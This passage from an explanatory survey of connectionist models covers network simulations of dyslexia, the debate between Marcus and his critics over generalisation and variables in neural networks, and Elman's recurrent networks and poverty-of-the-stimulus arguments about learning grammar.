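These networks also gave researchers a way to test theories of brain injury. They can remove units or connections, or add random noise to the weights, and see which abilities suffer. Because the loss of one particular unit can have a freak effect in a small network, Plaut and colleagues repeated each type of damage 50 times and averaged the results. They compared the network with two people with surface dyslexia, known as MP and KT:

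| | Common regular words | Rare regular words | Common exceptions | Rare exceptions | Invented words | Exception errors that were regularisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 95% | 98% | 93% | 73% | 95.5% | 90% |
| Network with 5% of connections from spelling removed | 96% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 90% | 66% |
| KT | 100% | 89% | 47% | 26% | 100% | 85% |
| Network with 30% of those connections removed | 49% | 43% | 38% | 28% | 45% | 26% |

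Mild damage to the network roughly reproduced MP's reading, but no amount of damage reproduced KT's. Once the network read rare exception words as badly as KT did, it could no longer read regular or invented words either. This was evidence against the obvious connectionist explanation of surface dyslexia, that it results from damage to the links between spelling and sound.

Plaut and colleagues proposed that those links were intact in such patients but had never become sufficient on their own. In their wider theory, a direct pathway from spelling to sound and a pathway through meaning both contribute to reading a word. Backpropagation changes weights only to the extent that errors remain, so if meaning already helps a reader to pronounce PINT, less error is left to train the direct pathway on that word.

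They did not build the pathway through meaning. Instead, during training they gave the sound units an extra push towards the correct pronunciation, with a strength of

S = 5 × log(f + 2) × t / (log(f + 2) × t + 2,000)

where f is the frequency of the word and t is the number of sweeps completed. The push starts at zero and rises towards 5, faster for common words. They also made every weight shrink slightly unless errors kept it large. Exception words need large weights to override the usual correspondences. As support from meaning grew, those weights therefore shrank, and the direct pathway gradually lost rare exceptions that it had once been able to read alone. No errors appeared as long as the support remained.

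The network read much like MP when the support was removed after 400 sweeps, and much like KT when it was removed after 2,000, good at regular and invented words but very poor at exceptions. Both patients had severe trouble understanding written words, as the theory requires. The theory also suggests that patients may differ because they relied on meaning to different degrees before their illness, and not only because some have more damage than others.

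Phonological dyslexia is the reverse case. If the direct pathway is damaged, a reader can still pronounce familiar words through their meanings but struggles to read a nonword such as RINT, which has no meaning. The connectionist theory therefore also has two pathways, but it differs from the dual-route theory in that its direct pathway can read many exceptions and neither pathway contains rules or a list of words.

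Some patients fit the theory less well. A man known as DRN had lost the meanings of many rare words but read rare exception words almost perfectly, making only two or three regularisations, such as "show" for SHOE. Plaut and colleagues suggest that his direct pathway had always been unusually capable. They admit that this explanation came after the fact and needs independent evidence.

Simulated damage has also helped explain why some symptoms occur together. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) studied a disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading RIVER as "ocean", confuse words that look alike, and read concrete words better than abstract ones. In a network that settles on a meaning, each familiar word has a region of patterns from which the network reaches the correct answer. Damage can move a word into the region of a neighbour with a similar meaning. Because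 words with similar spellings start the network from similar patterns, the same damage can also produce visual errors. Psychologists therefore need not assume a separate injury for each symptom.

Patients have usually had time to recover before they are tested, unlike a freshly damaged network. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph therefore damaged a copy of the 1996 network and then retrained it. Retraining turned the small initial disadvantage for rare exception words into a strong one, as in surface dyslexia. Damage to the direct pathway may explain more cases than Plaut and colleagues had thought, if some relearning follows. This explanation fits a single injury better than a progressive disease.

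### Rival models and a larger group of patients

Dual-route theorists also built working models, including the dual-route cascaded model (DRC), which Coltheart and colleagues published in 2001. Its word store uses the letter and word units from McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model, while its second route applies rules to the letters from left to right. Both routes send activation to the same sound units. Coltheart and colleagues simulated surface dyslexia by damaging the word store and phonological dyslexia by slowing the rule-based route.

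The left-to-right rules explain why an irregular sound at the start of a word, as in CHEF, delays readers more than one near the end. By the time the rules reach a late irregularity, the store has already supplied most of the word. A network that processes all the letters at once does not explain this as simply. Plaut (1999), in *Word Reading and Acquired Dyslexia*, responded to related evidence about word length by building a network that produces sounds in sequence and can return to a part of the word that causes difficulty. DRC has more trouble explaining the effects of friends and enemies, because a rule either applies to a word or does not.

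Conrad Perry, Johannes Ziegler and Marco Zorzi combined the two approaches in 2007. Their model, CDP+, keeps a store of whole words but replaces the rules with a network that learns by the delta rule. This network has no hidden units, so it learns the usual correspondences well and most exceptions poorly. CDP+ predicted people's reading times for individual words better than DRC or the 1996 network had. Its success favours learned, graded correspondences over fixed rules, but also shows that a model with a word store can use them.

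The same year, Anna Woollams and colleagues tested the link between meaning and reading exception words in 51 people with semantic dementia. Across 100 rounds of testing, a simple measure of their remaining knowledge of words and objects accounted for half of the variation in how well they read rare exception words. Three people at first read exception words normally despite a moderate loss of meaning, but all developed surface dyslexia as the disease progressed. The study is much stronger evidence than a few single cases. Coltheart, Jeremy Tree and Steven Saunders replied in 2010 that DRC could simulate the results more accurately. They argued that the disease damages the word store as well as meaning, and that a correlation between two declining abilities cannot show that one depends on the other.

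Brain imaging of healthy readers has since supplied some of the independent evidence that Plaut and colleagues wanted. In 2015 Paul Hoffman, Matthew Lambon Ralph and Woollams found that part of the anterior temporal lobe, a region involved in meaning, was more active when people read irregular words. The increase was larger in people who relied more on meaning to read, as measured by a separate test. Healthy readers therefore do differ in the way the theory had assumed for DRN and others. A direct test would measure this reliance before people fall ill. If the theory is right, those who relied most on meaning should lose irregular words earliest, a pattern that the loss of a separate word store gives no reason to expect.

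By 2026 neither family of models had displaced the other, but the dispute had narrowed. The 1996 network's performance refuted the claim that no single system can read both PINT and RINT, and CDP+ kept two routes but dropped fixed rules. The two sides still disagree about the source of the extra help that readers get with words like PINT. Connectionists trace it to meaning, which people also use to speak and understand, while dual-route theorists trace it to a store of whole words that could survive if their meanings were lost.

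## Can networks combine familiar parts in new ways?

The 1996 reading network could pronounce invented words because it had been trained on real words containing the same parts. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked what happens when a learner must apply a rule to something entirely new. People told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means. In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), Marcus argued that people extend such universal relationships to any item, which means generalising outside the space of the training examples, and that the popular networks of the time could not do this.

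### Copying a digit that was always zero

*Relations between Variables*, a chapter from one of Marcus's books, gives a small example. A learner sees four pairs and must complete a fifth:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Marcus trained a network with hidden units on examples in which the output was the same binary number as the input, and every number ended in 0. Given 1111, the network generally answered 1110. People answer 1111, because they take the task to be copying. The network's answer is just as consistent with the examples, since the last digit of every output was 0.

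This happens because backpropagation changes a weight only when the sending unit is active. The last input unit was always at 0, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The last output unit had a target of 0 on every trial, so training only pushed it towards staying off. The other three outputs' learning about copying could not help, because the weights into an output unit depend on that unit's own errors. In a one-layer linear network that starts with every weight at 0, training on the four pairs brings the first three outputs for 1111 to 1 and leaves every weight into the fourth at 0. Hidden units let outputs share some learning, but each output must still learn its own weights from the hidden units.

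Marcus showed that the same problem can occur with units that have been on during training. Another network had an extra input indicating whether to copy or invert a binary number, so that inverting 1110 gave 0001. It was trained to invert all 16 four-digit numbers but to copy only those ending in 0. It could not copy 1111, even though the last input and output units had both been active many times during inversion.

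A different design can copy any number, familiar or not. It uses a single linear unit to represent the entire number, connected to the output with a weight of 1. But such a network cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as which telephone number belongs to which name. Marcus regarded it as a rule built out of units and weights, with the input unit as the variable. His argument was therefore aimed at networks without operations on variables, and he accepted that other networks might have them.

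Marcus also did not claim that people always generalise so freely. In a 1996 experiment, Zoubin Ghahramani and colleagues secretly altered the feedback people received when they pointed at one or two targets with a computer mouse. People adjusted their aim most near those targets and less the further away they pointed, much as a network would.

### Elman's missing "boy"

Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), replied that "outside the training space" could mean two different things. The first is responding to a feature the learner has never perceived. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop neurons that respond to them, so Elman thought it reasonable for a network not to respond to an input it had never used. The second, which Elman considered the important case, is using a familiar word in a new position.

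To study the second case, Elman used a simple recurrent network, which receives a copy of its previous hidden state along with each new word. The network learned to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. In one set of 1,000 sentences, "boy" was sometimes a subject but never an object. After 5,000 training trials, the network still assigned "boy" a low probability after "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it predicted "boy" there along with the other words for people. "Boy" had occurred in many of the same contexts as "girl" and "Bob", for example before "eat" and "give", so the network represented these words similarly. It was less likely to predict "boy" as an object when "boy" was very common in other positions, since its absence as an object was then less likely to be due to chance.

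Marcus answered that this was not the kind of generalisation at issue, because many nouns can follow "talks to", whereas copying requires a different output for every input. When he trained the same type of network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even when it had seen "blicket" in other sentences.

Elman's and Marcus's results both hold, but they concern different abilities. Elman's result bears directly on systematicity, because it shows that shared contexts can let a network handle a word in a new role, though only with enough experience of the right kind. Marcus's result shows that shared contexts don't help when the answer depends on two items being the same, whatever they are.

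### Ga ti ga and ga ti ti

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn just such a pattern. Infants heard about two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". For some, all the sentences followed the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li". For others, they followed ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker behind a flashing light. The researchers measured how long each infant kept looking at the light, expecting a longer look when the pattern was unfamiliar. Each experiment tested 16 infants:

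| Patterns | Simpler explanation it addressed | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | Learning which syllable follows which | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 |
| ABA and ABB, with other syllables | Learning sequences of speech features, such as voicing | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 |
| AAB and ABB | Noticing only that some syllable repeats | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 |

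Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also tried Elman's network, which did not distinguish one such pattern from another when the syllables were new. At least nine models of the experiment appeared within a year.

*Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks* (Altmann and Dienes, 1999) described the model closest to Elman's, with an added layer of hidden units and some of the weights frozen during the test. As the network processed each new sentence several times, it could match the new syllables to the hidden patterns it had formed for the old ones. Its predictions were more accurate for sentences that followed the familiar pattern. Marcus then found a case where this account and the rule account lead to different predictions. After training on ABA and exposure to "wo fe wo", the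 network treated "fe wo fe" as less familiar than "fe wo wo", apparently because it had learned to expect "wo" in third place. When Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao tested infants on the same items, the infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as the rule account predicts.

Other replies questioned what counts as a rule. Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to report whether syllables repeated, and it then distinguished the patterns when given new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal now contained the rule, since whatever supplied the feedback had to apply "if x equals y, answer 1" to every pair of syllables. In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999), Seidenberg and Elman replied that using a rule to give feedback does not put a rule inside the network, which still learns from similarities between stimuli. They also complained that critics were stretching the word "rule" to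 cover whatever networks did.

Thomas Shultz's network gave each position in the sentence one unit and each syllable a number, such as 1 for "ga" and 3 for "li". Marcus thought this made every unit a variable. *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006) defended a network from the same line of work, showing that it detected when two syllables were nearly identical and used this to tell the patterns apart. Other connectionists had suggested that infants' hearing might register whether a sound repeats, in which case ordinary statistical learning could use that information to learn the patterns. The models that succeeded generally had some way to compare two items, regardless of what the items were.

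The infant result may not be robust. Andreea Geambașu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories and reported in 2022 that looking times did not differ between the patterns. But Marcus's argument about copying does not depend on infants, since adults can complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

### From "jump" to "jump twice"

Nearly twenty years later, the same weakness appeared in much larger networks. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must turn into sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The networks did well when the test commands differed only slightly from the training commands, so that they could mix and match parts they had seen. They failed badly when they had to use a new verb in combinations. In one test, the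 networks learned many commands with "walk" and other verbs but saw "jump" only on its own, and then had to carry out commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, proposed that networks need practice at this kind of task. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a standard transformer on 100,000 small artificial languages. In each language, some words stand for colours and others for operations on them, and the meanings change from one language to the next. For each language, the network receives 14 examples and a query, and training adjusts its weights to improve the answer. At test the weights are fixed, so the network must work out a new language from the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning.

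In one of these languages, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words are operations:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a learner first works out "wif blicket dax", which gives green red green, and then uses "kiki" to put blue in front, for an answer of blue green red green. A fourth colour word, "zup", appears only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but the queries combine it with other words.

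Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who received no practice on other languages:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one colour for every word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers at random according to their probabilities. When the best version always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into the training at about the rate that people made them, so the similarity in the types of error is less impressive. A symbolic model that was given the correct grammar and had the same biases predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network had a clear advantage only in a separate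 task, where people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without any examples.

The method also cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. But on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training, the network got every answer wrong. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network does not automatically handle forms of generalisation it was not trained on, and that it cannot produce a symbol it has never used.

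That last limit is the one Marcus identified. Each training language assigns the colours afresh, so every colour appears in every role, and no output stays fixed throughout training like the digit that was always zero in Marcus's experiment. The method therefore avoids the conditions under which his network failed, and does not show what would happen under them. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) nonetheless presents such training as a general remedy for the traditional weaknesses of networks. Griffiths and colleagues describe a second version, in which practice produces good starting weights and gradient descent then adapts them to each new task.

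### What the practice did not cover

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the released network more widely in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They used the version trained only on correct answers, which had performed best, and generated 100 new queries for the language that people had learned. They tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

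One of the unreliable queries was equivalent to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The network answered it correctly 46% of the time, though it could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which has the same structure and differs in one word. Accuracy also varied with the colour that "zup" stood for, from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, though nothing in the task makes yellow harder. Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised accuracy to 64%, which showed that their order also affected the answers, though it is irrelevant to the task.

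Goodale and Mascarenhas next changed the number of times that "fep" repeats a colour. All the rules in training had produced between two and eight colours. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to give it just once, and it could not reproduce examples of such rules that were in its input. A limit on length cannot explain the failure at one. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although it had been trained on shorter and longer repetitions. They expect people would have no difficulty, but they did not test any.

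A defender can reply that most of these rules lie outside the practised range, where Lake and Baroni had already predicted failure. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, therefore looked for failures within that range. Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on the standard test, but about three-quarters of the training queries had used at most one operation. They then showed it examples of two operations, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that preserves it, and asked it to apply reverse, keep and reverse in a single query. It got both the inner expression and the outer step right 98.8% of the time when asked about them separately, but it never got the whole query right. It answered queries with three reversals perfectly, so length was not the problem. About 80% of its wrong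 answers on the mixed query were what three reversals would have given.

This is the most damaging result for the claim that the method produces systematic thought, since the network's training included rules of both kinds and both appeared in its input. The network scored 95% on rules that combined a familiar left-hand side with a familiar right-hand side in a new pairing. It did far worse when a rule had a single unfamiliar property, such as an operation word in a new position, even with the same number of examples. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network puts new symbols into structures from its training and does not work out the rules. Nobody has yet tested people on these queries, so we don't know how many of the failures they would share.

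Networks can still behave like people on tasks similar to those they practised. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, the network did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Looking for variables inside a transformer

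Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network uses anything like a variable, so researchers have also looked inside. The experiment by McCoy and colleagues that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer found movable constituents in a network's representation of a sentence. In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues found something closer to Marcus's variables in Llama 3, a language model, when they gave it ABA and ABB patterns made of arbitrary words. They described three steps, each carried out by different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions:

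1. Heads in early layers mark each word by its relation to the others, for instance as the same as the first, regardless of which word it is.
2. Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which one comes next.
3. Heads in later layers retrieve the actual word that goes with the predicted mark.

Given "wo fe", the model can predict "first item again" and then look up "wo". Nobody built these steps in. Attention makes them possible because it can compare two positions and copy from one to the other using the same weights for any word, whereas Marcus's copying network had separate weights for each digit. This answers the claim that a network trained by backpropagation cannot acquire operations on variables, although the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text containing the individual words. It probably does not also refute the classical theory, since Marcus would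 call such a mechanism an implementation of a rule.

Willkomm and colleagues caution that this type of research has so far explained only single tasks, such as applying one operation, and not a whole grammar. They also caution that an experimenter can change a network's behaviour by altering its internal activity without having found the mechanism it normally uses.

### Language models and mathematical proof

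A language model trains on a huge variety of tasks, so it might have had the practice that Lake and Baroni's small network lacked. But GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, scored only 58% on their task. Willkomm and colleagues cite other studies in which language models solved the parts of a problem but not the whole, did worse when the symbols in a mathematical problem changed, or were more accurate on material that was common in their training data. Much of that work tested models that far stronger ones have since replaced, so we can't use it to establish the limits of the newest models.

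The clearest evidence that networks can combine familiar parts in new ways comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures, and computers checked some of the proofs step by step. A long proof contains many inferences that depend on the form of earlier statements, and a proof of an open conjecture cannot be a copy of one in the training data. It is therefore no longer plausible that systems built on neural networks can only fill familiar patterns of reasoning with new words.

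The proofs are weaker evidence about where this ability comes from. The models learned from mathematics and code that people had written. Where a program checks the proof, it rejects every invalid step, so the proof's validity depends partly on a classical program outside the network. A system can also make many attempts and keep the one that works, so a correct proof does not show that it would reliably handle every minor variation of the same argument, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about.

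### Evidence that could decide the matter

Willkomm and colleagues rank high scores on a standard test as the weakest evidence of systematicity. Tests that change one aspect of a rule at a time are stronger, but they can only show that a network isn't systematic, never prove that it is. The strongest evidence would be a grammar recovered from the network's internal activity that correctly predicted its answers, including its mistakes. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) would accept either an inspection of internal representations or a comprehensive set of tests on unfamiliar material. It also holds that networks need symbolic representations to apply rules consistently, which is the point in dispute.

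An informative experiment would train many transformers from different starting weights on the same broad range of languages, leaving out chosen combinations of rules. If nearly all of them developed the same mechanism for handling variables, and it worked on the missing combinations, connectionists could explain why such learners turn out systematic, as Fodor and Pylyshyn asked them to. Disabling the mechanism should then damage all the related abilities together. If broader practice only moved the failures to the next untrained combination, as Willkomm and colleagues suspect it might, the classical objection would still apply to this way of training. The experiment would also need to test people on the same queries, because a failure they shared with the networks would count against the premise that human thought is systematic, not against the network as a model of it.

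## Can grammar be learned from examples alone?

Lake and Baroni's network trained on 100,000 invented languages before it could work out a new one from a few examples. Children learn their first language without practising on others, mostly by hearing people talk. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that what they hear is not enough, and they must be born with some knowledge of the form grammars take. Connectionists replied with networks that learned grammatical patterns by predicting the next word, and language models have since taken the same method much further.

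### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known example concerns English questions. "The dog in the corner is hungry" becomes "Is the dog in the corner hungry?" A child could explain this with a rule based only on word order, which moves the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "is" or "can") to the front, or with a rule based on sentence structure, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results only when the subject contains its own auxiliary, as in "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", which no English speaker says. Moving the main clause's "is" produces the correct question, "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?"

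Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, set out what an argument of this kind has to establish. In outline:

1. Speakers know a particular fact about their language.
2. Nobody could learn that fact from experience without hearing sentences of a certain kind.
3. Children hear such sentences too rarely to learn from them.
4. Children learn the fact anyway, so they do not learn it from experience alone.

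Experiments by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama in 1987 supported the last step for questions, confirming that children learn the structure-dependent rule. Pullum and Scholz attacked the third step. Chomsky had said that a person might go through most of life without meeting a sentence that distinguishes the two rules, but he gave no counts. Pullum and Scholz thought this implausible because such sentences are ordinary. Examples include "Will those who are coming raise their hands?" and William Blake's line "Did He who made the lamb make thee?" They also noticed a tension in the claim, since if people hardly ever produce these sentences, some adults could have learned the wrong rule without anyone finding out.

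Another of their cases was the word "one". The linguist C. L. Baker had argued that children would need unusual luck to discover that "one" can stand for a whole phrase and not just a noun. Pullum and Scholz soon found an example in a television soap opera. One character asks where they make sensitive, supportive guys "like this", and another answers, "I've never seen one up close." The second speaker has obviously seen a guy before, so "one" must stand for the whole phrase and not just "guy".

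Even if examples can be found, children may not hear enough of them. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, accepted that the evidence existed but argued that it was insufficient. They proposed roughly estimating how much evidence a rule requires from the frequency of evidence for another rule that children learn at a known age. This is a better standard than "never" or "easily found", although it assumes that the two rules are about equally hard to learn.

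*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, 2011) moved the argument from strings of words to their meanings. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" but not "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", even though the second question also makes sense. In "Darcy is easy to please", someone else pleases Darcy, but in "Darcy is eager to please", Darcy pleases someone else. A learner that produced all and only the grammatical sentences would still have to learn which meanings each one can and cannot have. This raises the standard for any network trained only on text.

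Berwick and colleagues compare the child with a honeybee. In one experiment, young bees that had foraged only on a few sunny late afternoons still navigated correctly on an overcast morning. On returning to the hive, they danced as though they knew where the hidden sun was. They had never seen the morning sun, so they must have relied on something besides experience. The example makes this type of innate knowledge credible, but doesn't show that children have it. Berwick and colleagues also distinguish innate abilities specific to language from more general ones, and want to keep the first group as small as possible. Both sides therefore accept that children have innate abilities that help them learn, but disagree about how many of these are specific to grammar.

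### What a learner can infer from silence

A separate argument concerns negative evidence, which is information that a sentence is not part of the language. Adults seldom tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that a lack of negative evidence could make learning impossible.

In a simplified version, one possible language allows at most one "very" before "good", another allows at most two, and so on, while one further language has no limit. A learner must eventually settle on the right language, whatever order the examples come in. Suppose it sees only examples with at most one "very" until it guesses the first language, which it must do at some point if it can learn that language. It then sees examples with two until it guesses the second, and so on. All these examples also belong to the unlimited language, yet the learner keeps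 changing its guess and never settles on that language. A learner that guessed "no limit" early would avoid this problem, but if the language did have a limit, no example would show that the guess was wrong.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, point out that some sentences are more likely than others in real speech, which is not arranged by an adversary, and that a learner can use those probabilities. If a construction would make up one sentence in a thousand were it grammatical, the chance of not hearing it in 10,000 independent sentences is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Its absence is then good evidence that it is ungrammatical. The 1997 paper also cites a proof that a learner can acquire probabilistic versions of some of the languages in Gold's theorem from positive examples alone. Rohde and Plaut (1999) write in *Language acquisition in the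 absence of explicit negative evidence* that Gold's results do not apply if language comes from a random process of this kind.

Predicting the next word is one way to learn from what doesn't occur. Whenever a learner gives some probability to a word that doesn't come next, it has reason to lower that probability in the future. Gold's theorem is therefore not a general proof that children need innate grammar. But prediction doesn't help with Chomsky's questions, because if a construction is rare even when it is grammatical, its absence tells a learner little about whether it is allowed.

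### Elman's network

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) built the simple recurrent network to process sequences. Earlier models usually received a whole sequence at once, with separate units for each position. This set a maximum length and gave the same pattern an entirely different representation if it started one position later. Elman's network instead received one item at a time and kept a memory of its previous state.

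In symbols, for the word at time t:

hₜ = F(U xₜ + V hₜ₋₁)

yₜ = F(W hₜ)

Here xₜ is the list of input activations for the current word, hₜ the activations of the hidden units, and yₜ the output, which predicts the next word. U, V and W are tables of weights, and F is the sigmoid. After each word, fixed connections copy the hidden activations into context units, which supply hₜ₋₁ at the next step. Because hₜ₋₁ depended on hₜ₋₂, and so on back, hₜ can carry information about much earlier words, but only if the weights preserve it. Backpropagation adjusts U, V and W, with the next word as the target.

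Elman first tried his network on a stream of 0s and 1s in which every third digit was the exclusive-or of the two before it. After 600 passes through 3,000 digits, the error fell at every third digit, the only ones that could be predicted. Another network read 200 sentences one letter at a time, with no spaces. Its error was high at the start of each word and fell through the word, so the peaks roughly marked the boundaries. It had trouble with the "y" in "they", since "the" is already a word. Elman offered this as proof that the letter sequence contains clues to where words begin, not as a model of how infants find words.

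The most influential experiment used 29 nouns and verbs. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move", and joined them into one stream of 27,354 words. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that "cat" was more like "dog" than like "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and went through the stream six times.

Elman's network could not predict the exact next word, since several were usually possible, but its outputs came close to the proportions in which each word actually came next. Elman measured the match with the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual proportions. The cosine averaged 0.916, where 1 is a perfect match.

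Elman then averaged the hidden patterns for each word over all its appearances and grouped the words whose averages were most similar. Verbs separated from nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they needed an object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into groups that included food and breakable things. Nobody had given the network these categories. They helped it predict the next word, because words in the same category tend to be followed by the same words.

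Elman credited Tony Plate with pointing out a problem with the averaging. The hidden pattern for a word depends on the words before it as well as the word itself, so two nouns that follow similar words will have similar averages, perhaps even without any learning. The network's accurate predictions are separate evidence that it had learned about word classes, but the tree of categories may exaggerate how much of this knowledge lay in its response to each word.

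### Agreement at a distance

Learning grammar requires more than learning word classes. Rogers and McClelland illustrate this harder problem with the sentence "The man who owns dogs who chase cats likes ice-cream". The verb "likes" has to agree with "man", although two plural nouns and two other verbs come in between. A learner that relied on the nearest noun would choose "like". On the classical account, people succeed because they build a grammatical tree in which "the man" is the subject of the main clause.

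In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991), a network learned subject-verb agreement across relative clauses from an artificial language of about two dozen words. The language allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses, and its verbs differed in whether they took objects. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network predicted a plural verb after "chases", to agree with "boys" and not "Mary". It predicted a verb there rather than an object, although "chases" normally needs an object after it, because the object, "boys", had already appeared. After "boys who Mary", the network favoured verbs that take an object, since "boys" had to be the object of the coming verb.

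To find out how the network did this, Elman looked for the directions along which its 70 hidden activations varied most. One of these directions separated singular from plural main subjects. When the network processed two new sentences, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", its hidden states differed along this direction through the relative clause and converged at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer mattered. The hidden states followed roughly the same path for relative clauses as for main clauses, but in a different region.

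Elman's network became less reliable after about three levels of embedding, especially for clauses in the middle of a sentence. Its grammar allowed sentences like "Boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", which people also find very hard. Classical theorists attribute this difficulty to limited memory rather than to the grammar, but in Elman's network the same weights implement both.

Elman suggested that words in such a network are less like building blocks than like the numbers of a combination lock, each of which moves the lock into a new state that depends on the numbers before it. Rogers and McClelland conclude that "no innate principles of grammar are necessary", which is right for this language. But its sentences had no errors, most sentences in the last stage of training contained relative clauses, and the words had no meaning. The language children hear differs in all these respects,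 so the experiment disproves a claim about what networks can learn in principle but does not refute Chomsky's claim about the evidence children get.

### Did the network have to start small?

Elman's network had reached that result only when he began its training with simple sentences and gradually raised the proportion of complex ones. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) reports that the network failed when it was trained on the full language from the beginning. Oddly, it sometimes made a distant verb agree with its subject but not a near one, as in "The boys who the girl chase see the dog".

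Children do not get such a graded course, so Elman tried changing the learner. This network received the full language throughout, but at first lost its context after every three or four words. This span then grew in stages until the memory was unrestricted. The first stage took 12 passes through the data, compared with five when the sentences were graded, but the network performed equally well in the end. Elman concluded that a young child's limited memory might be an advantage, because it filters out complicated sentences until the child has mastered simple ones. The linguist Elissa Newport had made a similar proposal, called "less is more", to explain why children often learn languages better than adults.

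Rohde and Plaut tried to repeat the finding and got the opposite. They used a similar grammar but also varied how far meaning constrained the sentences. For example, "walk" could take an object only if the subject was a person and the object was a dog. For each of six versions of the language, 20 networks started with simple sentences and 20 with the full mixture. Starting with the full mixture gave better results overall, and starting with simple sentences was not better in any version. The advantage was greater when relative clauses always made sense with the nouns they described than when they did so only by chance.

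The way the network learns plausibly explains that last result. Its error signal goes back only through the current step, so no signal from the main verb reaches the moment when the subject appeared. The network therefore has to learn to keep the subject in its hidden state because it helps predict words that come sooner. If the subject is "dog", keeping it also helps predict "barks" inside the relative clause, and the information is still there when the main verb arrives.

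Elman's networks seem to have failed because of their settings, which differed from Rohde and Plaut's. Elman's weights started between −0.001 and 0.001, and Rohde and Plaut's between −1 and 1. With weights that small, the previous state has almost no effect on the current one, and learning through several layers begins very slowly, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's equations show. The learning rates and the measure of error also differed. Elman had repeated the failure with various settings, so it was not a single unlucky run, but it disappears under other reasonable settings, which makes it weak support for a theory of how children learn language.

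Rohde and Plaut argue that networks start small without any special arrangement, because they learn simple regularities before complex ones. In a reply to their 1999 article, Marcus (1999) questioned whether simple recurrent networks could remove the need for language-specific learning devices. The dispute over starting small was in one respect a side issue, because if Rohde and Plaut are right, Elman's approach needs fewer assumptions about children than he thought.

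### The same task on a much larger scale

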